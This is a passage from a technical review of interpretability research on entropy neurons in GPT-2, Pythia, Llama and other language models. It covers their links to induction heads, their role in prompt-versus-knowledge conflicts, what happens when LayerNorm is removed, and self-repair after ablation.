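where aᵢ holds the neuron's input weights, o_c is the output of component c, and s is the scale of the LayerNorm before the MLP. Each term is one component's direct contribution to the neuron's input.

For comparison, the researchers replaced the first 100 tokens of each sequence with a different passage from C4. The last 100 tokens stayed the same but no longer repeated the first 100. A component whose direct contribution changes greatly between the two versions helps explain why the neuron is more active during a repetition.

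For five of the six entropy neurons, including 11.2378, the direct contribution of the induction heads did not explain the change. Head L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 had strong direct effects. L11H8 can affect neurons in its own layer because attention runs before the MLP in each GPT-2 layer.

The induction heads' direct contribution was also often negative for neurons that became more active during a repetition, and it became more negative when the text repeated. Yet switching off the heads made these neurons less active. This can happen if the heads also act through later components. For example, if L5H1 directly lowers a neuron's input by 1 but causes later layers to raise it by 6, switching off L5H1 removes both effects and the input falls by 5.

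L11H8 and the MLPs in layers 8 to 10 are therefore good candidates for the missing part of the circuit. But the attribution shows only what they pass to the neuron, not what causes their output to change. A direct test would be to switch off L5H1 while holding the outputs of these later components at their original values. If they carry the signal, the neuron should remain active. Stolfo and colleagues left a fuller investigation of this part of the circuit to future work.

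The table lists the links in the proposed circuit for 11.2378.

| Link | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| L5H1 raises the neuron's activation | Switching off the head, with control heads | Shown |
| A common component of L5H1's output accounts for most of this | Replacing the output with its average | Shown for the second copy; its meaning is uncertain |
| L11H8 and MLPs 8–10 act on the neuron directly | Direct feature attribution | Measured, but not tested by intervention |
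| L5H1 acts through these later components | Small or opposite direct effect of the induction heads | Guessed |
| A component combines two signals like a logical AND | No effect of the average output in the first copy | Guessed |
| The neuron raises entropy during a repetition | Clipping its activation | Shown |
| It does so through the LayerNorm scale | Freezing the scale on ordinary text | Inferred for repeated text |

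### A neuron for the start of a repetition

The induction heads made a strong direct contribution to only one entropy neuron, 11.2870. In the 100-token repetitions, this neuron was highly active only on the first few tokens of the second copy, where it raised entropy. It also raised entropy in the natural six-token repetitions, where it stayed active throughout.

Stolfo and colleagues suggest that entropy neurons make the model less certain while there is still little evidence that the text is repeating. If a text contains "Mr. Smith" and later "Mr.", the next token could be "Smith" or another name. "Smith" becomes more likely if the words before "Mr." also match the earlier passage.

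L5H1 helps to activate this neuron at the start of the repetition and suppresses it later. Switching off the head lowered the neuron's activation on the first few tokens but raised it on the rest. Stolfo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the head's specialization in long matches. That explains the later suppression, since L5H1 becomes fully active only when the match is long enough. It is less clear why a head that responds weakly to short matches would activate the neuron at the start. The direct and indirect effects of L5H1 might have opposite signs and develop at different speeds, but this would need separate tests.

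### The same link in models that answer from documents

Exact copies of 100 tokens are rare in ordinary use. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents that a search system supplies, is more common. Kuleshova and colleagues tested whether induction heads also activate entropy neurons during RAG. They used instruction-tuned models with 4 to 13 billion parameters, whereas GPT-2 Small is a base model with about 0.1 billion.

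In three of the models, they replaced the outputs of the five heads with the highest induction scores with their averages over a reference dataset. They tested the models on questions about short passages, using only examples in which the induction heads were especially active. Replacing these outputs tended to reduce the overall activation of the entropy neurons, while replacing the outputs of five random heads changed it very little. The result for Llama 3.1 8B did not depend on the exact number of heads or neurons included.

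In GPT-2 Small, by contrast, an average output preserved most of the neuron's activation. The results probably differ because the averages were taken over different texts. Stolfo and colleagues averaged over repeated text only, which keeps the signal common to repeated text. An average over more varied text would contain less of that signal.

Replacing the induction heads' outputs also increased the entropy of correct answers and made those answers less likely. The heads therefore make the model more confident overall, even though they activate neurons that make it less confident. Similarly, in GPT-2 Small, entropy falls in the second copy, although neuron 11.2378 offsets part of the fall. *Context Copying Modulation* examines whether entropy neurons also affect copying when the prompt contradicts what the model has learned.

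Kuleshova and colleagues argue that these opposing effects make entropy a poor indicator of hallucinations, defined here as answers that the documents do not support. A correct answer copied from a document can have high entropy because copying activates the entropy neurons. To correct for this, they multiply a response's entropy by the sink rate, which measures how inactive the induction heads are. The sink rate is high when a head concentrates its attention on a single token throughout the response. In these models, that token is often a punctuation mark or line break rather than the first token, so forcing a head to attend to the first token might be a less natural way to turn it off than in GPT-2.

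The combined score detected hallucinations as well as or better than the strongest alternatives in most tests. It was less suited to answers that do not copy from the text. On correct yes-or-no answers, for example, the false alarm rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 43% with the combined score, compared with 31% with average entropy.

The sink rate alone distinguished hallucinated from supported responses with an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.73 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so combining it with entropy could improve detection even if entropy neurons played no part. The improvement therefore does not show that entropy neurons make entropy a poor detector of hallucinations. A more direct test would be to ablate the entropy neurons and measure whether entropy alone then detects them better.

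## Conflicts between the prompt and what the model has learned

Copying from the prompt is a mistake when the prompt is wrong. Consider the text "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". Induction heads favour "Italy", which followed the same words the first time, but a model that has learned some geography also has reason to predict "France". In *Context Copying Modulation*, researchers at BNP Paribas and Sorbonne University tested whether entropy neurons restrain copying in such cases. They removed the neurons and recorded how often the model's answer changed. They sorted the answers into three groups:

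- **Prompt answer:** the model repeats the false statement ("Italy").
- **Learned answer:** the model gives the answer it would give without the false statement ("France").
- **Neither:** the model gives any other answer, such as "Spain".

### Prompts that contradict the model

The prompts come from an earlier paper by the same team, *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2024). The team started with ParaRel, a dataset of facts that each link a subject to an object. They had each model complete the facts and took its completion as the learned answer, even if it was false. They dropped facts whose answer resembles the subject, such as the location of Princeton University Press. For each remaining fact, they took the three alternative answers of the same kind that the model gave the lowest probability and wrote a prompt with each. This gave about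 10,000 prompts per model.

The models answered by greedy decoding, always outputting the most likely token. Without ablation, they mostly gave the prompt answer. Learned answers were more common for subjects that appear often in the Pile, Pythia's training text.

The "neither" group is a mixture that can include correct answers. After the false statement that Harney County has its capital in Taiwan, Llama-3-8B answered "Burns", the actual county seat. This counted as "neither" because the model's learned answer was "Oregon". A change from "neither" to the prompt answer therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model gave up something it had learned.

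Tighidet and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's activations whether it would give the answer in the prompt or the one it had learned. In Pythia-1.4B, a classifier using activations from the 15th of 24 layers reached 87% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that earlier layers often determine the answer before the last layer's neurons can affect it.

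### Selecting neurons without the weight norm

The experiment covered five base models: GPT-2 Small, Pythia-1.4B, Phi-1.5, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. In the last layer of each, the researchers selected neurons with low logit variance and a high ρ, which measures how much of a neuron's output lies in the effective null space. Unlike Stolfo and colleagues, they did not require a large weight norm, because neurons with the other two properties have relatively small norms in Llama-3-8B.

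The researchers also used a larger effective null space. For GPT-2 Small, they counted the last 40 of 768 directions, compared with 12 in the earlier work, and for the other models they counted 2.3% of the directions instead of 1%. A larger space makes a high ρ easier to reach, so in GPT-2 Small a vector in a random direction would score about 0.23 instead of 0.125. Only about a dozen of the 40 directions have singular values near zero, and the others have more effect on the logits.

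The researchers gave no numerical cut-off for either measure. They chose the fewest neurons that clearly stood out, 12 of 8,192 in Phi-1.5. They did not report whether ablating the selected neurons changes entropy, or whether the effect passes through the LayerNorm scale. Earlier evidence exists for neurons of this kind in GPT-2 Small, but the neurons in Llama-3-8B were classified using only their weights. Some of these may instead cancel the extreme values that accompany attention sinks.

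### Three scores for changed answers

The researchers used mean ablation on all the selected neurons of a model at once, and compared each prompt's answer before and after. They defined three scores:

- **Global transition score:** the share of all prompts for which the answer moved from one group to another.
- **Conversion ratio to a group:** among the prompts that were not in the group before, the share that moved into it.
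- **Transition score from one group to another:** among the prompts that were in the first group before, the share that moved to the second.

Suppose a model gives 800 prompt answers, 100 learned answers and 100 answers that are neither. The ablation turns five "neither" answers and two learned answers into prompt answers, and one prompt answer into "neither". The global transition score is 8/1,000, or 0.8%. The conversion ratio to the prompt answer is 7/200, or 3.5%. This ratio combines a transition score of 5% from "neither" with one of 2% from the learned answer, so a high conversion ratio does not show which group the new prompt answers came from.

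As a control, the researchers repeated the ablation with 100 random sets of other neurons, each the same size as the set of entropy neurons.

| Model | Neurons ablated (approx.) | Answers that changed group | Percentile among random sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 6 | 0.3% | 98 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 9 | 0.1% | 92.5 |
| Phi-1.5 | 12 | 1.0% | 99 |
| Mistral-7B | 14 | 0.5% | 91 |
| Llama-3-8B | 10 | 0.5% | 99 |

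With roughly 10,000 prompts per model, these shares amount to 10 to 100 changed answers. A percentile of 91 means about nine of the 100 random sets changed at least as many answers as the entropy neurons. The results for Mistral-7B and Pythia-1.4B are therefore not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. *Context Copying Modulation* nevertheless states in its conclusion that the entropy neurons are consistently in the top 1% across models, although it gives the lower figures for these two in its limitations section.

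The researchers did not match the random sets for weight norm, so in GPT-2 Small the entropy neurons could change more answers simply because they write longer vectors. This explanation is less plausible in Llama-3-8B, where the entropy neurons have small norms.

### Where the new prompt answers come from

The transition scores show which answers changed. The table gives the two kinds of change that lead to a prompt answer, with the average for the random sets in brackets.

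| Model | From "neither" to prompt answer | From learned to prompt answer |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |
| GPT-2 Small | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |

In four of the five models, the increase over random ablation came mainly from answers that changed from "neither" to the prompt answer. Changes from "France" to "Italy" were rarer than under random ablation in Llama-3-8B, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B, and only slightly more common in Phi-1.5. Mistral-7B showed the opposite pattern, but its overall result was the weakest relative to random ablation.

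The researchers present the finding differently. Their opening diagram shows entropy neurons inhibiting "Italy" in favour of "France", and their examples are three cases in which Phi-1.5 gave up a learned answer. In one, its answer for the official language of Kentucky changed from English to Japanese. These cases are not typical of the ablation's effects. The project page for *Context Copying Modulation* does highlight the change from "neither" in Phi-1.5, but still calls the neurons essential to handling knowledge conflicts appropriately.

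The percentages also describe groups of very different sizes. In Llama-3-8B, the ablation changed 0.5% of all answers, including about 0.4% of the prompt answers and 9.4% of the "neither" answers. These figures are compatible only if fewer than 2% of the answers were "neither" before the ablation. The 6.2% of "neither" answers that became prompt answers therefore make up only about 0.1% of all prompts. At least twice as many prompts changed in the other direction, because 0.4% of the much larger group of prompt answers became learned answers. Even allowing for rounding, the ablation made Llama-3-8B copy from the prompt slightly less often, the opposite of what one would expect from removing a restraint on copying.

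In Phi-1.5, the same calculation suggests that the changes toward and away from the prompt answer roughly cancelled out. GPT-2 Small fits the claim best, because almost none of its prompt answers changed and some "neither" answers became prompt answers.

Some of this pattern may have little to do with copying. When a model answers "neither", several candidates may have similar logits, and the prompt answer is likely to be among them because the prompt has just mentioned it. Any disturbance would then turn some of these answers into prompt answers. The random sets partly support this reading because, in every model except Mistral-7B, they moved "neither" answers to the prompt answer more often than to the learned answer. Comparing the entropy neurons with random sets that disturb the logits equally strongly would show whether the entropy neurons specifically favour the alternatives to copying.

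The published error bars do not help much with these comparisons. They are labelled as three standard deviations but are narrow, for example 0.6% ± 0.2% for changes from learned to prompt answers in Mistral-7B. They probably show how precisely the average is known rather than how much the random sets differ from each other, because with so little variation it would be nearly impossible for nine of the 100 sets to change as many answers as the entropy neurons did. If so, a score outside the error bars could still be ordinary for a single random set.

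### Why rescaling cannot change a greedy answer

Entropy neurons are supposed to act through the LayerNorm scale, which rescales the logits without changing their order. A neuron that acted only in this way could not change a greedy answer, so the changes in this experiment must have come from something else. There are three likely sources.

**Direct effects.** Few if any neurons write only into directions that the unembedding matrix ignores. The entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues tested kept part of their effect when the LayerNorm scale was frozen, especially in Pythia. When two candidates are almost tied, a small direct effect is enough to change which one ranks first. If "Spain" has a logit of 5.00 and "Italy" 4.98, a neuron that raises the logit of "Italy" by more than 0.02 relative to "Spain" puts "Italy" first.

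The final LayerNorm's β adds a constant to each logit that the LayerNorm scale does not affect. Suppose "Italy" gets 4.0 from the context and 0.5 from β, while "the" gets 3.6 from the context and 1.0 from β. The totals are 4.5 and 4.6, so the model outputs "the". If ablating entropy neurons lowers the scale enough to increase the context's contributions by half, the totals become 6.5 and 6.4, and the model outputs "Italy".

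The researchers ablated about 6 to 14 neurons at once. Ten neurons that each shift the gap between "Spain" and "Italy" by 0.003 can together reverse their order, even if each neuron's direct effect is negligible.

Entropy neurons could restrain copying through β by changing the LayerNorm scale, but only in models whose normalisation has a β. In GPT-2 Small, β favours common tokens, so a larger scale gives more weight to defaults such as "the" and less to what the context suggests. This would fit the changes from "neither" to the prompt answer. Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B use RMSNorm, which has no β. Llama-3-8B had the highest rate of such changes, and only direct effects, alone or in combination, can explain them there.

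*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) offers some evidence of direct effects in GPT-2 Small. Balogh analysed the last MLP layer on 512,000 tokens of Wikipedia text and sorted its most interpretable neurons into groups. These neurons include four of the entropy neurons that Stolfo and colleagues studied. He describes 11.2123 and 11.2910 as pushing the output toward function words such as "the" and "in", and 11.584 and 11.2378 as suppressing wrong candidates. Removing neurons that favour "the" could help a name in the prompt become the top prediction.

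However, a list of the tokens that a neuron favours most doesn't show how strongly it favours them, and for a neuron with low logit variance the differences between tokens are small. When Balogh zeroed the group of five neurons that includes 11.2123 and 11.2910, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by only 0.2%. He did not freeze the LayerNorm scale, so this figure includes any effect through normalization.

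Greedy decoding thus hides the effect entropy neurons are known for. Sampling answers, or recording the probabilities of "Italy" and "France", would capture it. If ablating the neurons raises the probability of "Italy" from 0.67 to 0.87, the greedy answer stays the same, but the model copies more often when it samples. Repeating the ablation with the scale held fixed would also show which of the changed answers depend on LayerNorm.

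### The replacement value

The researchers calculated each neuron's average activation over the conflict prompts, all of which contain a repetition. If repetition raises a neuron's activation on all of these prompts, the average includes that increase, and mean ablation leaves it in place. This could be one reason so few answers changed. In their work on repeated passages, Stolfo and colleagues instead held the neurons at their average activation from before the repetition began.

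The researchers also tried four other replacement values. The table gives the share of answers that changed group, with the percentile among random sets in brackets. If a value three standard deviations from the average fell outside the neuron's observed range, they used the lowest or highest observed activation instead.

| Replacement value | GPT-2 Small | Pythia-1.4B | Phi-1.5 | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
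|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.3% (98) | 0.1% (92.5) | 1.0% (99) | 0.5% (91) | 0.5% (99) |
| Median | 0.2% (99) | 0.1% (74.5) | 1.1% (99) | 0.5% (92) | 0.1% (84) |
| Mode | 93.8% (100) | 0.1% (68.5) | 1.3% (98) | 0.5% (87) | 0.1% (60.5) |
| 3 standard deviations below mean | 0.5% (100) | 0.1% (96.5) | 1.2% (99) | 11.1% (99) | 0.9% (87) |
| 3 standard deviations above mean | 7.8% (99) | 1.5% (100) | 1.0% (95) | 2.3% (84) | 99.5% (99) |

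Phi-1.5 is the only model in which the choice hardly matters. In GPT-2 Small the share varies from 0.2% to 93.8%, but the percentile is always at least 98. The entropy neurons in these two models therefore seem to affect answers more than random neurons do. In Llama-3-8B the percentile drops to 84 at the median and 60.5 at the mode, so the result at the mean is fragile.

The largest shares are weak evidence of the neurons' normal function. Fixing about ten neurons at once near the top of their range moved 99.5% of Llama-3-8B's answers to a different group. Most of them had been prompt answers, so the model had almost entirely stopped copying. But it may also have stopped answering sensibly, and the researchers did not break these changes down by group. This model has no β, so rescaling cannot have caused the changes, and at such high activations the neurons must be changing the order of the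 logits directly. The replacement values could also be far above any the neurons reach on ordinary tokens if the standard deviations include the first token, where Llama-3-8B's last MLP cancels extreme values.

The mode, a neuron's most common activation, can be far from its average. According to Balogh, the activations of 11.2123 in GPT-2 Small form two clusters on ordinary text, one near 0.3 and a smaller one above 1.5. Even so, the 93.8% is surprising, because the modes should lie between the two extreme values in the table, which changed only 0.5% and 7.8% of the answers. Leaving β aside, this would be impossible with a single neuron, because each token's score before division by the scale changes linearly with the neuron's activation. A token with the highest score at both ends of a range therefore has the highest score everywhere in between. With six neurons it is possible if the modes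 combine low values for some neurons with high values for others. An error in estimating the modes could also explain the result. Ablating the six neurons one at a time would help to distinguish these explanations.

### Attention heads have a much larger effect

Other components affect the choice between the prompt and learned knowledge far more. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) compared base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that state a false fact. They identified five attention heads per model that favour the answer given in the prompt. Suppressing these heads in the base models reduced the share of prompt answers by 31 percentage points in Llama-3.2-3B, 41 in Qwen-2.5-3B and 83 in Gemma-3-4B. Suppressing random heads from late layers had almost no effect.

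These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.1% to 1.0% for entropy neurons because the models and prompts differ. But the gap is large enough to suggest that attention heads mostly determine which answer the model chooses, and that entropy neurons change the choice only when the two answers are nearly tied, if at all. According to the overview in *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026), researchers have also located the choice in sparse autoencoder features and in a single direction in one layer.

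The five models in the entropy-neuron experiment had no instruction tuning, which considerably changes how models handle such conflicts. Pandere and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-3B followed a one-sentence false statement in 68% of cases before instruction tuning and 26% after it. When they expanded the statement into a longer passage with supporting details, both versions followed it more than 95% of the time. Mostly the same attention heads mattered before and after tuning. Pandere and colleagues did not examine entropy neurons, so it is unknown whether these contribute to the greater resistance after tuning.

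No independent team appears to have repeated the experiment with entropy neurons. *MemoReason* (2026), a test of how learned knowledge affects reasoning about a supplied text, cites the result as evidence that entropy neurons suppress copying, but contains no ablations. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues restated the claim without new data in *Modulation de la Copie du Contexte*, for a French conference in 2026.

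## What happens when LayerNorm is removed

Freezing the LayerNorm scale stops a neuron from acting through it during a single measurement, but the model still relies on LayerNorm. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) removed this pathway permanently by fine-tuning four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to work without any LayerNorm. They then measured the effect on entropy neurons and calibration.

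### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed divisor

The researchers replaced the LayerNorm scale s, which differs from token to token, with a constant s̄:

FakeLN(x) = γ ⊙ (x − m) / s̄ + β

Here s̄ is the average LayerNorm scale over the tokens in a training batch. Once the final LayerNorm has this form, a last-layer neuron adds a fixed pattern of logits multiplied by its activation, regardless of what else the residual stream contains, so it can no longer act as a temperature.

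Replacing every LayerNorm at once damaged the models beyond repair, so the researchers went in stages. For GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers, they used 500 training steps of about half a million tokens each, all from OpenWebText:

1. They fine-tuned for 20 steps with every LayerNorm in place.
2. From step 20, they replaced the LayerNorm before each MLP, one layer every two steps.
3. From step 68, they replaced the LayerNorm before attention, but only for the queries and keys, which determine where a head attends.
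4. From step 116, they replaced it for the values, which carry the content that a head copies.
5. At step 188, they replaced the final LayerNorm, and then trained the model without normalization until step 500.

They also added a penalty to the loss to keep training stable:

ℒ_aux = λ · E[(s − ŝ)²]

The penalty applies to the residual stream just before the final LayerNorm and pushes every token's scale toward the batch average ŝ. This average excludes first tokens and end-of-text markers because their scales are unusually large. The penalty complicates the test because it discourages the differences in scale between tokens that entropy neurons are supposed to produce.

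As a control, the researchers fine-tuned a second copy of each model on the same data for the same number of steps, with LayerNorm intact and no penalty. GPT-2 Medium's loss on OpenWebText fell from 2.815 to 2.764 when they removed LayerNorm, but fine-tuning alone lowered it further, to 2.739. Without the control, removing LayerNorm would have seemed to improve the model. The control accounts for the extra training but doesn't separate the effect of removing LayerNorm from that of the penalty, which would take a third copy trained with both LayerNorm and the penalty.

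### Three neurons that stop working

To find entropy neurons, Baroni and colleagues ranked last-layer neurons by weight norm divided by logit variance. In GPT-2 Medium, the top three were 1083, 1108 and 3144 in the original model, the control and the LayerNorm-free model. They mean-ablated each neuron on 1,000 sequences from the Pile, after filtering out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

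In the original model, ablating any of the three neurons raised the loss, and neuron 3144 had the largest effect. The effects were much smaller in the control and disappeared in the LayerNorm-free model. Ablating all three together lowered the original model's entropy by just over 3% and changed its loss by about 0.1%, but changed neither in the LayerNorm-free model.

The experiment confirms that calibration neurons depend on LayerNorm. Most of this result follows from the algebra, though, because a neuron that writes into the effective null space can hardly change the output once the LayerNorm divisor is constant. Beyond the algebra, the experiment shows that fine-tuning did not give these neurons a new function.

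Weights alone can be misleading about whether a neuron affects the output. After LayerNorm was removed, the three neurons stopped affecting the output but kept their large norms and low logit variance. Weight decay would have reduced an unused weight by at most 0.3% in 500 steps of fine-tuning, so the norms still reflect the original pretraining.

### Entropy falls and calibration error rises

Without LayerNorm, GPT-2 Medium became more confident. Its average entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and its expected calibration error (ECE) rose to 0.034. The paper prints the original ECE as 0.0019, but this is probably a typo for 0.019, since the 95% confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020. With that correction, the ECE grew by a factor of about 1.8 rather than 18.

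The three neurons can explain only part of the 0.33 fall in entropy. Ablating them in the original model lowered entropy by roughly 0.09, about a quarter of that amount. Other entropy neurons may account for some of the rest. Fine-tuning may too, since the 0.33 is the difference between the LayerNorm-free model and the original, not the control.

GPT-2 XL shows why that matters:

| GPT-2 XL | Original | Control | LayerNorm-free |
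|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | 2.396 | 2.358 | 2.381 |
| ECE | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Loss | 2.542 | 2.540 | 2.568 |

The LayerNorm-free model has lower entropy than the original but higher entropy than the control. In this model, fine-tuning alone can account for the fall in entropy. Calibration still became slightly worse without LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues tested the neurons' contribution more directly in GPT-2 Small. They ablated the top three neurons in the control and compared it with the LayerNorm-free model. The average entropies matched, at about 2.785, but the LayerNorm-free model's loss was still about 0.06 higher. They conclude that its overconfidence has more complex causes than the disabled neurons. It may also be that the neurons account for the difference in average entropy, and the remaining difference in loss comes from less accurate predictions. Comparing the two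 models' calibration would help decide between these explanations.

### What the small loss gaps imply

Removing LayerNorm had little effect on the loss. The table gives the loss on the filtered Pile.

| Model | Original | Control | LayerNorm-free | LayerNorm-free minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 | 0.065 |
| Medium | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 | 0.063 |
| Large | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 | 0.009 |
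| XL | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 | 0.017 |

Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap to the control. The 2025 paper concludes from these results that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it.

Loss is a poor measure of how much entropy neurons matter, so the small increase in loss when removing LayerNorm disables them does not show that they are unimportant. Near the best-calibrated confidence, small errors in confidence raise the loss very little. In the earlier example of two-option predictions that are right 70% of the time, a confidence of 0.7 gives an average loss of 0.611. Raising the confidence to 0.75 adds only 0.006 to the loss, or about 1%, while entropy falls by 8%. Raising the confidence to 0.8 adds 0.028.

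By the same arithmetic, overconfidence appears to cause little of the loss gap in GPT-2 Medium. In the two-option example, being overconfident by 3.4 percentage points, the LayerNorm-free model's ECE, would add about 0.003 to the loss, compared with a gap of 0.063. This is only a rough guide, because real predictions involve many more options and larger errors on some tokens, but most of the gap probably has another cause.

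The gap is also closer to a measure of how replaceable the neurons are than of what they contribute in a normal model, because fine-tuning gave other components a chance to take over their work. Ablating the three neurons changes loss by only about a thirtieth as much as entropy, in relative terms. This is weaker evidence of a specialized role than it seems, because many small disturbances to a well-trained model would change entropy more than loss. Ablating random neurons in the same way would show how unusual the ratio is.

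### Ordinary fine-tuning also weakens the neurons

The control kept its LayerNorm, but a few hundred steps of training on ordinary web text removed much of the neurons' effect on the loss. This is a problem for the simple account that LayerNorm alone determines whether these neurons work.

One possible cause is a change in the unembedding matrix, U. Baroni and colleagues computed the singular values of U for GPT-2 Small and Medium and found that fine-tuning made its effective null space slightly smaller. The top entropy neurons, neuron 584 in Small and neuron 1083 in Medium, still wrote mainly into this space, but also partly along directions at its edge that U no longer mapped to nearly zero. The null space was almost identical in the control and the LayerNorm-free model, so fine-tuning caused the change, not the removal of LayerNorm.

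The researchers present this only as a possible explanation. A smaller null space would give the neurons a larger direct effect on the logits, but it would not by itself stop them from changing the LayerNorm scale. Their activations may also have changed. Measuring the activations and the mediated share before and after fine-tuning would distinguish these possibilities.

The singular values of U fall toward zero more gradually in larger GPT-2 models, which makes the null space less distinct. In GPT-2 XL, fine-tuning did not noticeably shrink the null space, and the neurons had much less effect. According to the appendix, ablating the top three neurons in the original GPT-2 XL made confidence "increase rather than decrease", unlike in the smaller models. But ablation had already increased confidence in GPT-2 Medium, so the researchers probably meant that entropy increased. If so, these three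 neurons make GPT-2 XL more confident, and the selection rule does not reliably find neurons that raise entropy.

### Other possible causes of overconfidence

Removing LayerNorm changes much more than the last layer. In GPT-2 Medium, the first token's residual stream grows to a length of about 3,600 with LayerNorm but stays between about 300 and 500 without it. The share of attention heads that place at least 30% of their attention on the first token also falls, from 55% to 45%. Baroni and colleagues suggest that without LayerNorm, attention heads and MLPs receive inputs of more variable size, which may make them worse at representing uncertainty. In slides for the 2026 conference, they still list the cause of the overconfidence as an open question.

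Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, offer another explanation. With a final LayerNorm, doubling the residual stream vector leaves the logits unchanged, so training cannot reduce the loss by making the vector longer. Without the LayerNorm, doubling the vector also doubles the logits. This lowers the loss if the correct token already has the highest logit, just as halving the logits raised the loss in the earlier three-token example. Kanavalau and colleagues prove that training pushes the vector to grow in every such case, and call the result "logit chasing". In small models they trained on children's stories, logits grew rapidly when they removed the final normalization without constraining the scale in another way.

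The proof covers only tokens the model already predicts correctly. When the model is wrong, larger logits usually increase the loss, and over a representative set of tokens the two effects balance at a calibrated temperature. A model with LayerNorm can also raise all its logits by enlarging γ or U. Logit chasing alone therefore does not explain why a model fine-tuned for a few hundred steps on fresh text would be overconfident.

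Removing LayerNorm can cause rare, extreme failures. LayerNorm gives the residual stream a fixed length before γ and β apply, which limits how large any logit can become. Without this limit, the average loss of GPT-2 XL on the unfiltered Pile rose to 130, although the median stayed close to the original model's. The increase came from three of the 10,000 sequences, which contained characters such as tabs in positions where they had never appeared during fine-tuning. The loss on some of their tokens exceeded one million.

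Kanavalau and colleagues avoided this failure by fading LayerNorm out gradually and penalizing deviations from one fixed scale. In the earlier method, the target scale moved with each batch. Their version of GPT-2 XL without any LayerNorm had a loss of 2.65 on the same data, and a version that kept only the final LayerNorm had a loss of 2.53. The second version would be useful for studying entropy neurons, since they should still work in it. If it were as overconfident as the version without any LayerNorm, disabling these neurons could not be the main cause of the overconfidence.

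### Why direct logit attribution can be wrong by half

LayerNorm also distorts measurements of what a component does. For example, direct logit attribution keeps the LayerNorm scale from the original run, so it doesn't account for how removing the component would change that scale.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 10, an attention head contributes 1 of that, and the LayerNorm scale is 2. Direct logit attribution predicts that removing the head lowers the logit to 9. But if removing the head also shortens the residual stream, so that the scale falls to 1.9, the logit becomes 9 × 2/1.9, or about 9.47. It falls by about 0.53, roughly half the predicted amount.

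Baroni and colleagues compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small:

actual effect = U · LN(x) − U · LN(x − c)

error = average |attribution − actual effect| / average |actual effect|

Here c is the head's output. They call the first quantity the "direct effect", but it includes the change in the LayerNorm scale, which Stolfo and colleagues excluded from their measure of the same name.

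The error in the correct token's logit averaged 49% in the original model and 58% in the control. It was zero in the LayerNorm-free model, where the two quantities are mathematically identical. The published formulas do not subtract the average logit over the vocabulary, so part of the error may be a shift common to all tokens. Softmax cancels such a shift, so the error in the predicted probabilities could be smaller.

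Removing LayerNorm did not improve attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation with one from another prompt. That method must have other sources of error, such as the nonlinear steps in attention and the MLPs.

### How normalization hides part of an ablation

The head in the example contributes 1 to the logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.53. Rushing and Nanda (2024) call this compensation self-repair in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* and define it as the difference between the observed change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's own contribution. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3.

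They had expected later attention heads and MLPs to cause nearly all of it, but found that the final LayerNorm contributes too. If ablation changes the scale from S to S′, the correct token's logit z changes by

Δz = (S/S′ − 1) · z + (S/S′) · Δc

where Δc is the change in the head's contribution at the original scale. When S′ is smaller than S, the first term amplifies the logit that remains. In the example, it adds 0.53 and the second term subtracts 1.05.

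The scale usually falls because the outputs of different components tend to point in similar directions, especially when they favour the same token, so removing one shortens the residual stream. Rushing and Nanda measured this for one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most to the correct answer.

| What replaces the head's output | Tokens on which the scale falls |
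|---|---|
| Its output on unrelated text | 90.7% |
| Its average output | 98.8% |
| Zero | 100% |

Pythia models make it possible to isolate this effect because the attention heads and MLP in each layer run in parallel, so only the final LayerNorm can respond when a last-layer head is removed. For some heads, zero ablation even raised the correct token's logit on tokens where the head had contributed positively to it.

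LayerNorm compensated for about 30% of a head's contribution, on average, across many layers in several models. Rushing and Nanda treat this figure as a sign that the effect exists, not as a precise estimate. They limited the value for each token to between 0% and 100%, which discards cases where LayerNorm made the effect of losing the head worse and so tends to raise the average.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1 to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7 in response, ablating the head removes both effects and the logit falls by only 0.3. A few neurons often accounted for much of this repair, but which ones varied between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most important on more than 16% of the tokens examined. Rushing and Nanda suggest a connection with suppression neurons.

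Because of self-repair, a fall in entropy after an ablation is not enough to identify an entropy neuron. Removing any component that lengthens the residual stream can lower entropy. Rushing and Nanda recommend either freezing LayerNorm during the ablation or avoiding zero ablation. But freezing LayerNorm would hide most of an entropy neuron's effect, so researchers need to measure these neurons both with the LayerNorm scale frozen and with it free to change, as Stolfo and colleagues did.

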